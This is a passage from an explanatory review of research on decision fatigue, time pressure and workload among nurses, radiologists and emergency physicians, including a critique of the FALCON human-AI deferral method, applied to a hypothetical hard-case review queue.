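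The Swedish comparison seems precise enough to detect an effect of the Scottish size, so the two results do seem to conflict. With the conversion used for the parole boards, the 49% rise in the odds in Scotland is about d = 0.22. The Swedish comparison should show a smaller difference, because it averages over several calls on each side of a break and nurses may already be tiring again by the fifth call. If breaks are about two hours apart, nurses have been working roughly an hour longer since their last break in the calls before a break than in the calls after it. At the Scottish rate, an extra hour should produce a difference of about d = 0.10, but the Swedish interval ends at 0.02. This calculation is approximate because the two studies use different scales.

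Flexible analysis could be part of the reason. Allan and colleagues planned four analyses and corrected for running four, but they also had to decide what counted as a cautious decision, what counted as a break and which calls to leave out. With three reasonable options for each choice, they could have run 27 analyses. However, the effect per call had a p-value of 0.001, and 27 independent attempts would produce a result that strong by chance less than 3% of the time, so chance and flexible analysis are not a very convincing explanation on their own.

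Time of day is a more serious problem for this literature in general. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. People who call at midnight may be more seriously ill, partly because ordinary clinics are closed, and this would produce the same pattern as decision fatigue. In afternoon and night shifts, nurses also gave the highest rating more often as they took more calls. Allan asked why this increase would be misleading when shifts start at different times. Andersson and colleagues replied that most shifts start within two or three short periods, so nurses still tend to take their later calls later in the day.

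But Allan and colleagues had adjusted for the hour of the day in Scotland, so a difference between morning and evening callers can't explain their result, though a difference between busy and quiet spells might. When NHS 24 was very busy, it put urgent calls first and had nurses phone the less urgent callers back later. The analysis left out these outgoing calls, so the remaining calls in busy spells were more urgent. Nurses also had fewer 15-minute gaps in those spells. Calls that came long after a gap would therefore come from busy spells more often, and would need a cautious decision more often, even if the nurses never got tired.

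An invented example shows that this could matter. Suppose 75% of callers need urgent attention in quiet spells and 85% in busy ones. If four-fifths of the calls just after a gap come from quiet spells, and four-fifths of the calls long after a gap come from busy ones, the rate of cautious decisions rises from 77% to 83%. That is nearly the whole Scottish effect. Adjusting for the hour would remove some of this rise, but not the part caused by differences between days, such as a busy Saturday and a quiet Tuesday. Nobody has tested whether this happened at NHS 24. The Swedish break comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it required nurses to be busy both before and after the break.

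The two teams also defined breaks differently. Both inferred them from gaps between calls, but the Scottish team required at least 15 minutes and the Swedish team accepted 8 to 40. An earlier version of the Swedish plan allowed up to 60 minutes, which Allan thought would include too much paperwork and other work off the phone. The team lowered the limit, but a nurse might still spend an eight-minute gap finishing notes. If many of the Swedish "breaks" were not restful, the comparison would underestimate the benefit of real ones. The Scottish definition has a similar weakness, since some nurses spent the gaps at their desks waiting for a call.

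The jobs also differed. Scottish calls lasted 15 minutes on average and Swedish calls 7.6, so each call may have demanded more of the Scottish nurses. Allan suggested that software could have limited how much the Swedish nurses' decisions varied. Those nurses used a system that guided them through a caller's symptoms, though the researchers had no data on how they used it. NHS 24 also had decision software, so this doesn't obviously explain the difference.

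On balance, the Swedish result is the better evidence about breaks, because the team fixed the analysis in advance and compared similarly busy periods. It is less convincing than it could be because the researchers did not know when nurses were resting.

### What the Swedish result leaves open

Andersson and colleagues did not measure whether ratings were correct. A tired nurse who tells one person with a heart attack to wait and sends one person with a cold to hospital has made two serious errors without changing the average urgency rating. The personal default might not reveal these errors either. The study therefore found that tired nurses did not become much more cautious or habitual, but it could not determine whether they made more mistakes.

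The study also can't exclude small effects, which can matter in a large service. The estimated difference in urgency between the end and the start of a shift was 0.07 points, equivalent to nurses rating one call in 14 a step higher. The top of the interval is about 0.145 points, or one call in seven. For the personal default, the interval is consistent with a nurse who normally chooses it half the time choosing it 55% of the time near the end of a shift.

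Neither study measured how tired the nurses felt. Both used time and calls as a substitute, so a nurse who had slept badly could count as fresh. Andersson and colleagues stressed that they were questioning whether fatigue affects decisions, not whether workers get tired or whether tiredness may harm them. They wrote that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy without evidence from the organisation concerned. Allan replied that managers still have a problem to solve if boredom or low motivation causes the changes found in other studies, and Andersson's team added a sentence saying so.

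The Swedish nurses worked through a mixed queue, giving 32% of rated calls the lowest urgency and 16% the highest. Urgency isn't the same as difficulty, since an obvious heart attack is urgent but easy to classify. Still, a queue like this almost certainly contains plenty of straightforward calls, so the null result is weak evidence about a full shift of calls that are all difficult to judge.

### Why counting positive studies doesn't settle it

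The two studies are a small part of the research on fatigue in healthcare. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, which Allan also co-authored, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) searched 14,740 records and found 82 relevant studies, 72 of them quantitative. In these studies, 45% of the tests of decision fatigue showed a significant effect, in decisions about diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and treatment.

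If fatigue had no effect and every test were sound, only about 5% should be significant, so chance alone can't explain a figure of 45%. But at least two very different situations could produce it:

- Fatigue always affects decisions, but the studies are so small that each test has only a 45% chance of detecting it.
- Fatigue never affects decisions, but 42% of the tests pick up some other pattern, such as sicker patients arriving later, and 5% of the rest are significant by chance.

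Counting significant results can't distinguish these situations or mixtures of them. It also ignores effect sizes and gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Publication bias, which probably inflated the early results on ego depletion, would also raise the count.

The count can depend on the choice of statistical test. The Swedish result for urgency at the end of a shift would be significant in a conventional test for an increase only (p = 0.03), but not in a test for a change in either direction (p = 0.06). In the published analysis, the same result counts as evidence of 22 to 1 against fatigue.

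Maier and colleagues concluded that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. This makes the count harder to interpret, because researchers can treat both a rise in one kind of decision and a fall in another as support. For example, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* that Australian GPs prescribed more antibiotics as the day went on, but fewer statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) and osteoporosis drugs. The researchers found no convincing effect for benzodiazepines (sedatives) or opioids.

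This is still better evidence than a simple trend over the day. Most of the findings held up in confirmatory analyses, and Allan pointed out during the Swedish review that patients who need a statin have no obvious reason to come in the morning. Andersson and colleagues accepted that time of day is a bigger problem in some settings than in others. The antibiotic result is harder to interpret, because people with sudden infections may get the appointments left late in the day.

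More preregistered studies would help with flexible analysis and selective publication. Preregistration lets readers see that researchers chose their measures and assumptions before they knew the result, but it wouldn't fix a poor measure of rest or an unrealistic assumption about effect size, as the Swedish study illustrates.

### Breaks in a hard-case queue

Allan and colleagues cite some evidence that breaks help, though for outcomes other than the quality of difficult judgements. In one study, breaks of 20 to 30 minutes more than made up for a decline in students' test scores over the day. In another, breaks of only three minutes limited a fall in workers' productivity. Hospital staff washed their hands less reliably as a 12-hour shift went on, but the decline was smaller when they had more time off between shifts.

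Clinicians often believe that fatigue affects their decisions. In interviews for *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*, GPs and advanced nurse practitioners said that the quality of their decisions generally declined over long shifts, and that they tried to counter this by taking breaks, changing their shift patterns, following guidelines and consulting colleagues. Their accounts are a good reason to investigate, but people may notice that they feel tired without being able to tell whether they are deciding worse.

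Confidence-based routing could make the same breaks less effective. Before routing, a reviewer in the invented queue described at the start sees about 30 cases in the two hours between breaks, six of them hard. After routing, the reviewer sees about 11 in the same time, ten of them hard. If tiredness depends on effort rather than on hours or the number of decisions, the reviewer may need breaks more often. The helpline studies did not measure how hard each call was, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

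Extra breaks are easy to try, but they leave less time for each case unless the employer also lowers the throughput target. In the invented queue, if the target stayed at 36 cases a day, two additional 15-minute breaks would cut the time for each case by 50 seconds, from about 11 minutes. To keep the original handling time, the employer would have to lower the target to about 33.

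## Radiologists reading long scans one after another

Reading CT colonography scans is more sustained work than the nurses' calls. A radiologist searches CT images of the whole colon for cancer and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. This often takes 20 to 30 minutes, and most patients have nothing serious. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, found that radiologists detected fewer polyps in the later scans of a day. Tiredness could explain this, but so could hurrying or a difference between the patients.

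### Fewer polyps on later scans

Obaro and colleagues collected 5,191 scans that seven experienced radiologists at two NHS hospitals reported between 2012 and 2015. They numbered each radiologist's scans by their order in the day and counted the patients in whom endoscopy or surgery later confirmed a polyp or cancer. The confirmed detection rate was 12.3% on the first scan of the day (95% confidence interval 11.0% to 13.9%) and 7.6% on the fifth or later (6.1% to 9.4%). In a model that adjusted for differences between radiologists and hospitals, the odds of a confirmed finding fell by 7% with each successive scan.

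The drop is smaller in the model than in the raw figures. If the odds of detection fall 7% with each successive scan, the detection rate goes from 12.3% on the first scan to 9.5% on the fifth, and would not reach 7.6% until the eighth or ninth. Part of the raw drop may come from who read the late scans. The three radiologists with the most scans had the three lowest detection rates, 8.8% combined, against 14.1% for the other four. If those three read half of the first scans and nearly all of the late ones, detection would fall from about 11.4% to 9% even if no one got tired.

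The detection rate also depends on the patients:

detection rate = share of patients with a polyp × share of those patients whose polyp the radiologist finds

Suppose 15% of patients have a polyp and the radiologist finds 82% of them, for a detection rate of 12.3%. If the radiologist tires and finds only 51%, the rate falls to about 7.6%. The rate would fall just as far if the radiologist still found 82% but only 9.3% of the later patients had a polyp. A falling detection rate therefore shows that the radiologist is missing more polyps only if the early and late patients are alike. Obaro and colleagues had no second reading of the scans that radiologists had called normal, so they could not check directly for missed polyps.

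Both hospitals normally reported scans in date order, but Obaro and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have read some urgent scans first. Urgent patients are probably more likely to have something wrong. The researchers answer that this would hardly explain a decline over five successive scans at two hospitals with different routines. That is not a strong defence, because if some days bring one urgent scan and others bring four, the share of urgent patients also falls gradually over the first few scans. Leaving a doubtful scan until the next morning would have a similar effect, much as the parole judges may have held long cases over until after a break.

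### Twenty minutes a scan

Obaro and colleagues inferred reading time from the gap between one signed report and the next, because nobody had timed the radiologists. If a radiologist signed off a chest X-ray at 9:00 and a colonography at 9:30, the colonography counted as 30 minutes. They excluded gaps under five minutes, which suggested that the radiologist had read the scan earlier, and gaps over an hour, which suggested an interruption. The remaining gaps could still include shorter interruptions, such as a ten-minute phone call. To compare radiologists, they averaged reading times only for scans with no reported polyp, because describing and measuring a polyp takes extra time.

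Radiologists who read more slowly than others at their own hospital found more polyps. In the fitted line, each 16% increase in reading time corresponded to a 1% increase in the detection rate, presumably one percentage point. But the line was fitted to only seven radiologists, and the slower ones may also have been more careful or more skilled. Between the two hospitals, the faster one had the higher detection rate. Its radiologists averaged 17.4 minutes on a normal scan and found polyps in 12.2% of patients, compared with 34.6 minutes and 9.5% at the slower hospital. Differences in patients, software or the other organs that radiologists checked could explain this, so it does not show that faster reading is better.

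Obaro and colleagues propose a minimum of 20 minutes for each scan, a desirable standard of 30 minutes for a normal scan, and no more than four scans without a break. They suggest a four-hour session of about eight scans, split into two blocks with a half-hour break between them. That leaves about 26 minutes for each scan, which meets the minimum but not the desirable standard.

They model a minimum time on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In one study, doctors who took less than six minutes to withdraw the camera had less than half the detection rate of slower colleagues. Many services in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States now use withdrawal time in normal examinations as a measure of quality.

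A minimum time would help radiologists resist a manager who wants a scan read every ten minutes. The case for setting it at 20 minutes is weaker. Obaro and colleagues took that figure from the average for the first scan of the day at the faster hospital, not from evidence that radiologists miss more when they spend less than that. A radiologist can also meet the minimum by leaving the images open during a phone call. And unless the hospital hires more staff, longer readings could leave more scans unread, which the researchers consider worse than an imperfect report.

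The limit of four scans is even harder to support from their data, because they counted scans from the start of the day and had no record of breaks, so a fifth scan might have come right after lunch.

### A million mammograms in a different order

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally working through a batch in the same order. If their attention fades as they go, both will be least attentive for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having the two readers work in opposite orders would help. Software randomly assigned each batch either to the same order for both readers or to opposite orders, in which one reader started with the mammograms the other read last.

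The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres, with a median of 35 women in a batch. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they went through a batch in opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The researchers had expected about one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, which is just above the interval's upper limit.

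Reversing the order also made no difference at the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader. This makes it less likely that reversal failed because second readers followed the first decision, which they could look up at most centres. Individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer on the 40th case as on the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). But the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case.

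A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as a single CT colonography, so the team returned to the trial records to study longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which meant over two hours' work for most of them. They analysed data from about 1.07 million women and also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

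As readers worked through 200 cases, their recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Neither the cancer detection rate nor sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers found, changed significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that readers became more accurate because they sent fewer healthy women for further tests. The researchers recommended that screening programmes let readers work without interruption for as long as they choose.

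That conclusion is less certain for long sessions than for short ones. For every five additional cases since a break, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise, so a moderate loss after two hours is still possible.

In the trial, unlike in Obaro and colleagues' study, readers took the same batches in opposite directions. Recall rates and reading times fell in both directions, so a difference between early and late patients cannot explain those trends. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a Norwegian study of about three million readings, shows why detection rates alone can mislead. Readers correctly recalled 7.2 women per 1,000 in the first three places of a batch and 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th, a steeper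 proportional drop than in CT colonography. Yet estimated sensitivity fell only from 88.7% at the tenth place to 87.7% at the 60th, so most of the drop in detection seems to be due to which women came first rather than to missed cancers. The British results would also be compatible with a one-point fall in sensitivity.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that as a session goes on, readers want stronger signs of cancer before they recall a woman. At the start of a session, British readers recall many women with very faint signs, few of whom have cancer, so they can later drop some of those recalls and miss few cancers. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* reports that Craig Abbey's team found a similar pattern with three-dimensional mammograms, with recall rates and reading times improving through a batch while sensitivity stayed the same.

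Mammogram readers work through a mixed queue of mostly easy cases. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as skilled and pressurised but "frequently intellectually nonchallenging". The readers set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. Those who felt their attention slipping could stop, so the results from late in long sessions may come mainly from readers who still felt fresh. A reviewer with a queue of hard cases and a throughput target may not be able to stop when their attention slips.

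### Making radiologists read faster

Ordinary records are a poor guide to how reading speed affects errors, because difficult scans take longer to read and are also easier to get wrong. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, describes a study in which errors were associated with longer reading times, but this is little reason to think that reading faster would prevent errors. To measure the effect of speed, researchers have to control how long radiologists spend on each scan.

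In a small experiment in 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested whether reading faster led radiologists to miss more. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, which averaged about ten minutes a scan, and another 12 of similar difficulty in half the time. They made six major misses in 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

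The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but its size is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from 3 to 30 percentage points, and accounting for there being only five radiologists would probably widen it. Five of the 16 misses at double speed were on the simplest scans, so hurrying affected simple scans as well as hard ones. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study with cases closer to radiologists' usual workload.

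Andrew Plumb, one of Obaro's co-authors, worked on an experiment on speed in colonography, *Increasing navigation speed at endoluminal CT colonography reduces colonic visualisation* (2017). Its 12 videos, which contained eight polyps in total, travelled through the colon at four fixed speeds from 1 to 4.5 centimetres a second. The 23 radiologists clicked a mouse when they saw a polyp. They identified polyps in 73% of viewings at the slowest speed and 61% at the fastest.

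Eye tracking suggests one reason. The share of the radiologists' gaze that fell in the central quarter of the screen rose from 86% at the slowest speed to 97% at the fastest, where they hardly looked at the edges. This matters because 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors are failures to notice something visible, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016). But false alarms also fell, from 37% of videos to 26%, so the radiologists may partly have clicked less rather than seen less. Unlike at work, they also could not slow down or go back.

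Recent controlled experiments on time pressure have used simpler displays and participants who were not radiologists. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues (2025) had people look for a T among L-shaped distractors in two displays, one after the other. Participants could cut the first search short to get to the second. As time pressure increased, they stayed accurate in the first search but became less accurate in the second. Searching for letters for a few seconds is too different from reading scans to predict how many polyps a radiologist will miss. But the results suggest that people under a deadline may stay accurate on the current case and leave too little time for the next one, which over a day would look very much like fatigue.

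### Tired or hurried?

At the faster of the two hospitals in the colonography study, the average reading time fell from 19.9 minutes on the first scan to 16.4 on the fifth or later, so tiredness and hurrying would be hard to separate there. If the relationship between slow reading and detection also applied within one radiologist's day, the shorter reading time would lower detection by only about one percentage point. At the slower hospital, reading time stayed the same through the day, yet Obaro and colleagues describe the decline in detection as consistent across both hospitals. Hurrying is therefore a poor explanation at the slower hospital. This is the best evidence for fatigue in their study, although a difference between early and late patients could still explain the decline.

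Tiredness that builds up over the day does not seem to explain the errors in a Dutch study led by Ömer Kasalak. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that radiologists worked 21% harder on days when they made an error, but that errors were not significantly more common towards the end of the day. However, a day with more scans has more opportunities for error. If the error rate per scan never changed and daily workloads had a standard deviation of 46% of their average, the average error would still fall on a day that was 21% busier than usual (0.46² = 0.21). So the 21% figure alone does not show that heavy workloads make radiologists less accurate.

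Night shifts also mix the two causes. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a study of emergency reports, found that senior staff corrected night reports no more often than daytime ones. But the junior radiologists reported about 20 cases an hour at night and 26 by day, so the slower pace may have made up for tiredness. Alshabibi, Alhujaili and colleagues (2025), in *Radiologists are Human Too*, measured exhaustion more directly by giving 30 mammogram readers a questionnaire. The most exhausted readers scored lower on one measure of accuracy (0.213 compared with 0.383), but the questionnaire measured burnout from work in general, not tiredness after a run of cases.

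Only the experiments by Sokolovskaya's and Plumb's teams clearly show an effect of speed, because those teams deliberately changed the speed. No study here isolates fatigue in the same way. To do that, researchers could give radiologists comparable scans at the start and end of a demanding session, with the same reading time for each.

The results on speed are the more immediate warning for a hard-case queue. In the hypothetical queue, raising the target from 36 cases a day to 72 would halve the time for each case, as Sokolovskaya's experiment did, yet 72 is still below the mixed queue's old rate of 100.

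## Emergency physicians with many complex patients at once

Unlike the radiologists, emergency physicians rarely deal with one case at a time. While one patient's blood test is at the laboratory, a physician may examine a second patient and write up notes on a third. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) studied how handling several patients at once affects decisions in the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). When a physician's other patients were more demanding, the physician ordered more tests, chose less specialised ones and admitted more patients to the hospital. This fits the idea that people think less about each case when they have a lot on their minds, but the physicians may simply have had less time.

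### Measuring the load

The data cover 76,001 visits by adults between July 2017 and June 2019. Handel and colleagues couldn't judge a patient's complexity from the treatment, because a busy physician might order extra tests for everyone and so make every patient look complicated. They used predictions instead:

1. Take what the hospital knew before a physician got involved, such as the main complaint, vital signs, age and the triage nurse's urgency score.
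2. From this, predict how many orders the patient will need, how long the physician will spend on notes and how many specialists the physician will consult.
3. Combine the three predictions into one complexity score, which is never below zero.
4. Whenever the physician makes a decision, add up the scores of all the other patients that physician has dealt with in the last 90 minutes of the shift.

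A physician's load reflects both the number of other patients and their difficulty. Three other patients who score 1 each make a load of 3, and three who score 3 each make a load of 9. But the number of patients accounted for 86% of the variation in load and their difficulty for only 14%, so the results mostly describe physicians with more patients rather than the same number of harder ones.

The results can be read as cause and effect only if chance decides how busy a physician is when a patient arrives. Emergencies are unscheduled, and UCSF physicians normally take the next patient from a shared board, starting with the most urgent and longest-waiting, when they can see only the complaint and the urgency score. Handel and colleagues compared each physician's decisions at busier and quieter moments, holding constant the complaint, the urgency score, the time of day and the stage of the shift.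 As a check, they found that patients' other characteristics strongly predicted how many tests they received but hardly predicted which kind of physician they got or how busy that physician was.

Chu (2024), in *Task Allocation and Training in Nonprofit Emergency Departments*, describes assignment in the same department as less random. Residents, or physicians in training, chose patients with guidance from senior physicians, who gave the residents a large share of the complex ones. If the senior physicians also steered complex patients away from overloaded residents, busy residents would have had patients who needed fewer tests, which would hide part of the effect rather than create it.

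Experience is a more difficult problem. Chu found that residents went from about three patients a shift to almost eight over four years, so a resident's busiest moments tend to come later in training. Handel and colleagues do not list this growth in experience among their controls. Chu also found that experienced residents placed about as many orders per patient as new ones, so the problem probably matters more for time spent on notes than for orders.

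### Broader tests

The table shows how decisions changed with load. A standard deviation is how far load typically was from its average, and five hours into a shift it was a little over half the average load. Common tests are the 25 that physicians ordered most often.

| Outcome | One standard deviation more load | Busiest fifth of moments against quietest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in each batch of orders | +4% | +9% |
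| Common tests | +7% | +18% |
| Rarer tests | −5% | −17% |
| Time spent editing the patient's notes | −7% | −23% |
| Medication orders | No change | No change |

The total number of tests rose slightly, by about one for every 20 batches of orders, and most of the increase came from the busiest fifth of moments. The kind of test changed more strikingly. For chest pain, busy physicians relied more on the standard blood tests for heart damage and chest imaging.

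Handel and colleagues explain this with a model in which physicians get information by thinking or by testing, and each piece of information halves the range of possible diagnoses. A heavier patient load makes thinking harder but doesn't make tests harder to order. Suppose a physician with few patients halves the range three times by thinking and once by testing, which leaves 1/16 of it. With many patients, the same physician might halve it once by thinking and twice by testing, which leaves 1/8. The busy physician knows less despite ordering more tests, and also admits patients more readily, because admission in the model is insurance against a wrong diagnosis.

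Handel and colleagues did not observe the physicians' reasoning directly, so they estimated how far the first tests narrowed the possible diagnoses, based on the final diagnoses of patients who had received the same tests. A one-standard-deviation increase in load raised the number of diagnoses that remained plausible by only about 1%. This measure partly repeats the finding about common tests, because a test that physicians order for many conditions does less to narrow the diagnosis.

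Time pressure could produce the same pattern. A physician with four patients in 90 minutes has about 22 minutes for each, and one with eight has about 11. Ordering the standard set of tests and writing a short note are both quick. The study can't separate the effects of mental load from those of time pressure, because the same patients add to both.

### More admissions, but was there harm?

Physicians admitted 24% of patients overall. An increase of one standard deviation in load raised this by about two percentage points, or roughly one extra admission for every 50 patients. The same physician was 28% more likely to admit a similar patient in the most loaded tenth of visits than in the least loaded tenth.

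The 28% figure is probably too high. For admissions, Handel and colleagues used the highest load the physician reached during the patient's visit, and a longer visit leaves more time for a high peak. Suppose a physician is extremely busy in one 90-minute period out of ten, at random. A patient who stays for one period has a 10% chance of overlapping a busy period, and a patient who stays for four has a 34% chance. Patients who need admission may well stay longer, so the loads recorded for them would tend to be higher even if load had no effect on admission. Handel and colleagues controlled for how late in the shift the physician last dealt with the patient, which removes some of this bias but perhaps not all. The results in the table don't have this problem, because they use the load at the moment of each decision.

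Physicians might also admit patients to free up space when the department is full. Handel and colleagues reply that the department was above 80% of capacity in only about 10% of their observations, but Chu describes the examination rooms as almost always full. Both could be right, because Handel and colleagues included about 25 hallway bays as well as 35 rooms in the department's capacity, so every room could be occupied at 58% of capacity. Their better argument is that the total number of patients in the department was similar whether or not individual physicians had heavy patient loads.

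The extra patients whom busy physicians admitted seem to have been healthier than the usual admissions. They were about half as likely to have a high urgency score, had about half as many abnormal vital signs and were less likely to die in hospital, so some of them might have been fine at home.

Readmissions within 30 days did not detectably change. The estimates are compatible with a rise of up to about 0.3 percentage points per standard deviation of load, against an average of 3.9%. The study was too small to give a useful estimate of the effect on deaths. Unchanged readmissions don't show that thinking less was harmless, since the extra admissions may have protected patients from the effects of weaker diagnoses.

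Simpler decisions are not always worse. In a study of emergency departments across New York State, Shanmugam (2020) found that physicians with little spare mental capacity shifted treatment and admissions towards high-risk, uninsured patients, and reported that the quality of care improved. In another chapter of the same dissertation, Shanmugam found that tired parole judges used simple rules of thumb and that the resulting decisions were cost-effective.

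Handel and colleagues compared moments at the same stage of a shift and used the load from earlier in the shift only as a control, so they did not test whether fatigue builds up with the number of decisions. Their results therefore don't conflict with the null result from the Swedish nurses.

### Open cases in a review queue

A reviewer who finishes each case before opening the next has a load close to zero by this measure, however hard the cases are. The results apply better to reviewers who keep several cases open while they wait for a missing record or a colleague's opinion. Confidence-based routing could make such waits more common, because a hard case is more likely to need something that isn't in the file. To tell whether reviewers are overloaded, an employer should therefore count open cases as well as finished ones.

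The safe choice may also do more harm in a review queue than in an emergency department. An unnecessary night in hospital is expensive and unpleasant, but the patient still gets care. An overloaded visa officer who takes the safe option may refuse someone who qualified.

### Picking easier patients when busy

Physicians who can choose their next patient can also cope by picking an easy one. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 90,000 visits to an emergency department on the US East Coast, where physicians picked patients from a shared queue. Each additional patient already in a physician's care raised the odds of picking an easy patient, meaning one with a low urgency score, by 18%. If a physician normally picks an easy patient 18% of the time, three additional patients would raise that to about 26%.

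Choosing easier patients is appealing because, at a typical workload, they took roughly half as long as more serious ones. But physicians with a stronger tendency to do this took 5.6% longer per patient overall, after adjusting for difficulty, and generated less billable work per patient. One possible reason is that they missed the practice of treating harder patients.

KC and colleagues divided physicians into two groups by how strongly they favoured easy patients when busy. A physician who is already slow has more reason to look for easy patients, so comparing the groups does not show that picking easy patients makes physicians slower. The 2020 journal version, also called *Task Selection and Workload*, used six years of data and reached a similar conclusion. Physicians who chose easier patients seemed to get through more work in a shift, but not once the researchers adjusted for its complexity.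 They also learned less, in that easy cases did less to improve their speed.

Why people do this is less clear. The 2017 version, which included a laboratory experiment, attributed it to the good feeling of finishing a task and found no support for a sense of progress as the cause. The 2020 version attributes it to fatigue and a sense of progress. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report the origin of the data in their joint papers, the other three researchers say that Gino handled the published laboratory study and that they never had its raw data. Gino was not involved in the data for the hospital study, so the hospital study is safer to rely on.

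A hard-case queue largely removes this way of coping. In the invented queue, routing leaves the reviewer only about three easy cases a day to turn to when work piles up. The reviewer can still choose the least difficult file, but is more likely to have to catch up by hurrying, asking for more documents or referring cases onward.

### Giving the next patient to the least loaded physician

If load affects decisions, an employer could spread it more evenly among physicians. Handel and colleagues simulated assigning each arriving patient to the physician on shift with the lowest load, without adding staff. Their estimates imply that tests per patient would fall from 4.55 to 3.76 and the admission rate from 23.8% to 22.2%.

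These savings are probably overestimated. The simulation uses the highest load during each visit, so it has the same problem with long visits. It also holds many other factors constant. For example, a physician might have a low load because the shift is about to end, and would soon have to hand a complex new patient over to someone else. Handel and colleagues describe the simulation as suggestive.

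Some hospitals no longer let emergency physicians choose their patients. *The durability of operational improvements with rotational patient assignment* studied a department where an algorithm assigns patients to physicians in rotation, and cites earlier work that linked this system to better operational results in its first year. Rotation stops physicians from picking easy patients, but it can still assign one physician three complex patients in a row.

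The same idea could work for reviewers with several open cases if the software accounted for how demanding those cases were before assigning another. It would help less when everyone already has a full day of hard cases, because nobody would have a light load and be able to take the next one.

### Software that tracks a reviewer's fatigue

A different adjustment, called FALCON, has software take over some decisions when it predicts that the reviewer will be tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* because existing methods for dividing cases between software and people generally assume that a person's accuracy is constant.

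FALCON chooses who decides each case based on the case itself and the number of cases the reviewer has already decided in the session. During training, the system gets a reward for every correct decision, whoever makes it, and a penalty if it sends the reviewer too many or too few cases overall. An employer might want people to decide 55% to 65% of cases.

To train the system, Zhang and colleagues assumed a fatigue curve. Accuracy rises briefly as the reviewer warms up and then falls:

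accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases decided so far, m is the value of n at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its base, and k sets how steeply accuracy falls. In one of their examples, the peak is 100%, the base is 70% and k is 0.1. For a session of 100 cases, m would be 37.5, and the reviewer would be about 96% accurate after 20 cases, 85% after 38 and 73% after 60. If the software would get 80% of the remaining cases right, it should take over after about 44 cases.

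Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. They simulated the experts, whose accuracy followed curves of this kind. FALCON beat four earlier methods on all four sets. On the everyday objects, it averaged 74% accuracy across different shares of human decisions, compared with 71% for the best alternative. When Zhang and colleagues trained each method for a particular fatigue pattern, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points with experts who hardly tired and 5 points with experts who tired rapidly.

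FALCON's advantage may not come from protecting tired experts. In the simulation, an expert's accuracy depends only on how many cases they have decided, not on which cases or when. An expert who decides 60 images out of 100 gets the same number right on average, whatever order the software chooses. When the number of human decisions is fixed, the advantage must come from something else, such as a better choice of which images the software keeps instead of sending to the expert. Knowing the fatigue curve is more useful for deciding how many cases to send.

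But no real person took part in the tests, and nobody knows the right fatigue curve for a given reviewer. Zhang and colleagues tried one based on a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still came out ahead. However, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no clear loss of sensitivity over sessions twice that long. If a reviewer doesn't tire as the curve predicts, the software will take over decisions that the reviewer would have made better.

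FALCON's assumptions fit a hard-case queue especially poorly. It assumes that every case is equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It would therefore rate the reviewer in the invented queue as much less tired after routing, even though the reviewer gets more hard cases. It also assumes that nobody recovers during a session, so a lunch break would not change its estimate of fatigue.

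Even with an accurate curve, taking over from a tired reviewer means giving the software cases it was unsure about. That makes sense only if the software is more likely to be right than the reviewer at that moment. An employer could instead hold the cases until the next morning or pass them to a colleague who has just had a break, but FALCON doesn't include either option.

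## Laboratory experiments on speed and accuracy when every item is hard

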